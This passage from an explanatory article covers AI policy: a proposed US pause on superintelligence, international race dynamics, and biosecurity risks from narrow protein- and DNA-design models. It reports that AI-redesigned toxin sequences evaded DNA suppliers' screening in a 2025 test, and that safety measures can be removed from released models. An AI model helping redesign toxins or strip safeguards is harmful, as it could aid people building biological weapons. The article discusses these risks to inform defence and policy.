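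International competition makes any limit harder to keep. According to Roll Call, Donald Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed global control of AI. The bill would instruct the US government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin before any other country had agreed to stop. Aguirre replies that a race between the United States and China only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". If both governments came to believe this, each would have a reason to stop even without trusting the other, but a government that believed it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to build it.

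Checking compliance also gets harder as progress speeds up. The treaty's drafters believed in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if adopted then, but warned that better AI or new development methods could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. AlphaFold's success is not evidence about any of this, because nobody had to give up a more profitable system to use it.

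### Narrow systems can also do harm

An AI tool can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. A model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its behaviour can help someone design a medicine, but a person with bad intentions might use the same predictions to make something harmful. Systems that propose new biological sequences pose a greater risk than those that only predict the shape of a known protein. Someone would still need laboratory skill, equipment and materials to turn a design into a weapon.

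In 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them, but not all. The test showed a weakness in the screening, but because the researchers did not make the proteins, it did not show whether every redesigned version would be harmful.

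Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model released in 2025 that can write DNA sequences. This makes misuse harder, but anyone can download and retrain Evo 2. Aguirre warns that people can usually remove the safety measures from a released model and argues for strong restrictions on what developers may publish. Such restrictions would make it harder for outside scientists to test and improve models the way they did with AlphaFold.

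Government safeguards have been uneven. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a hundredth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a narrow model, a general agent or a person, but only if the buyer can't go to a supplier that doesn't screen.
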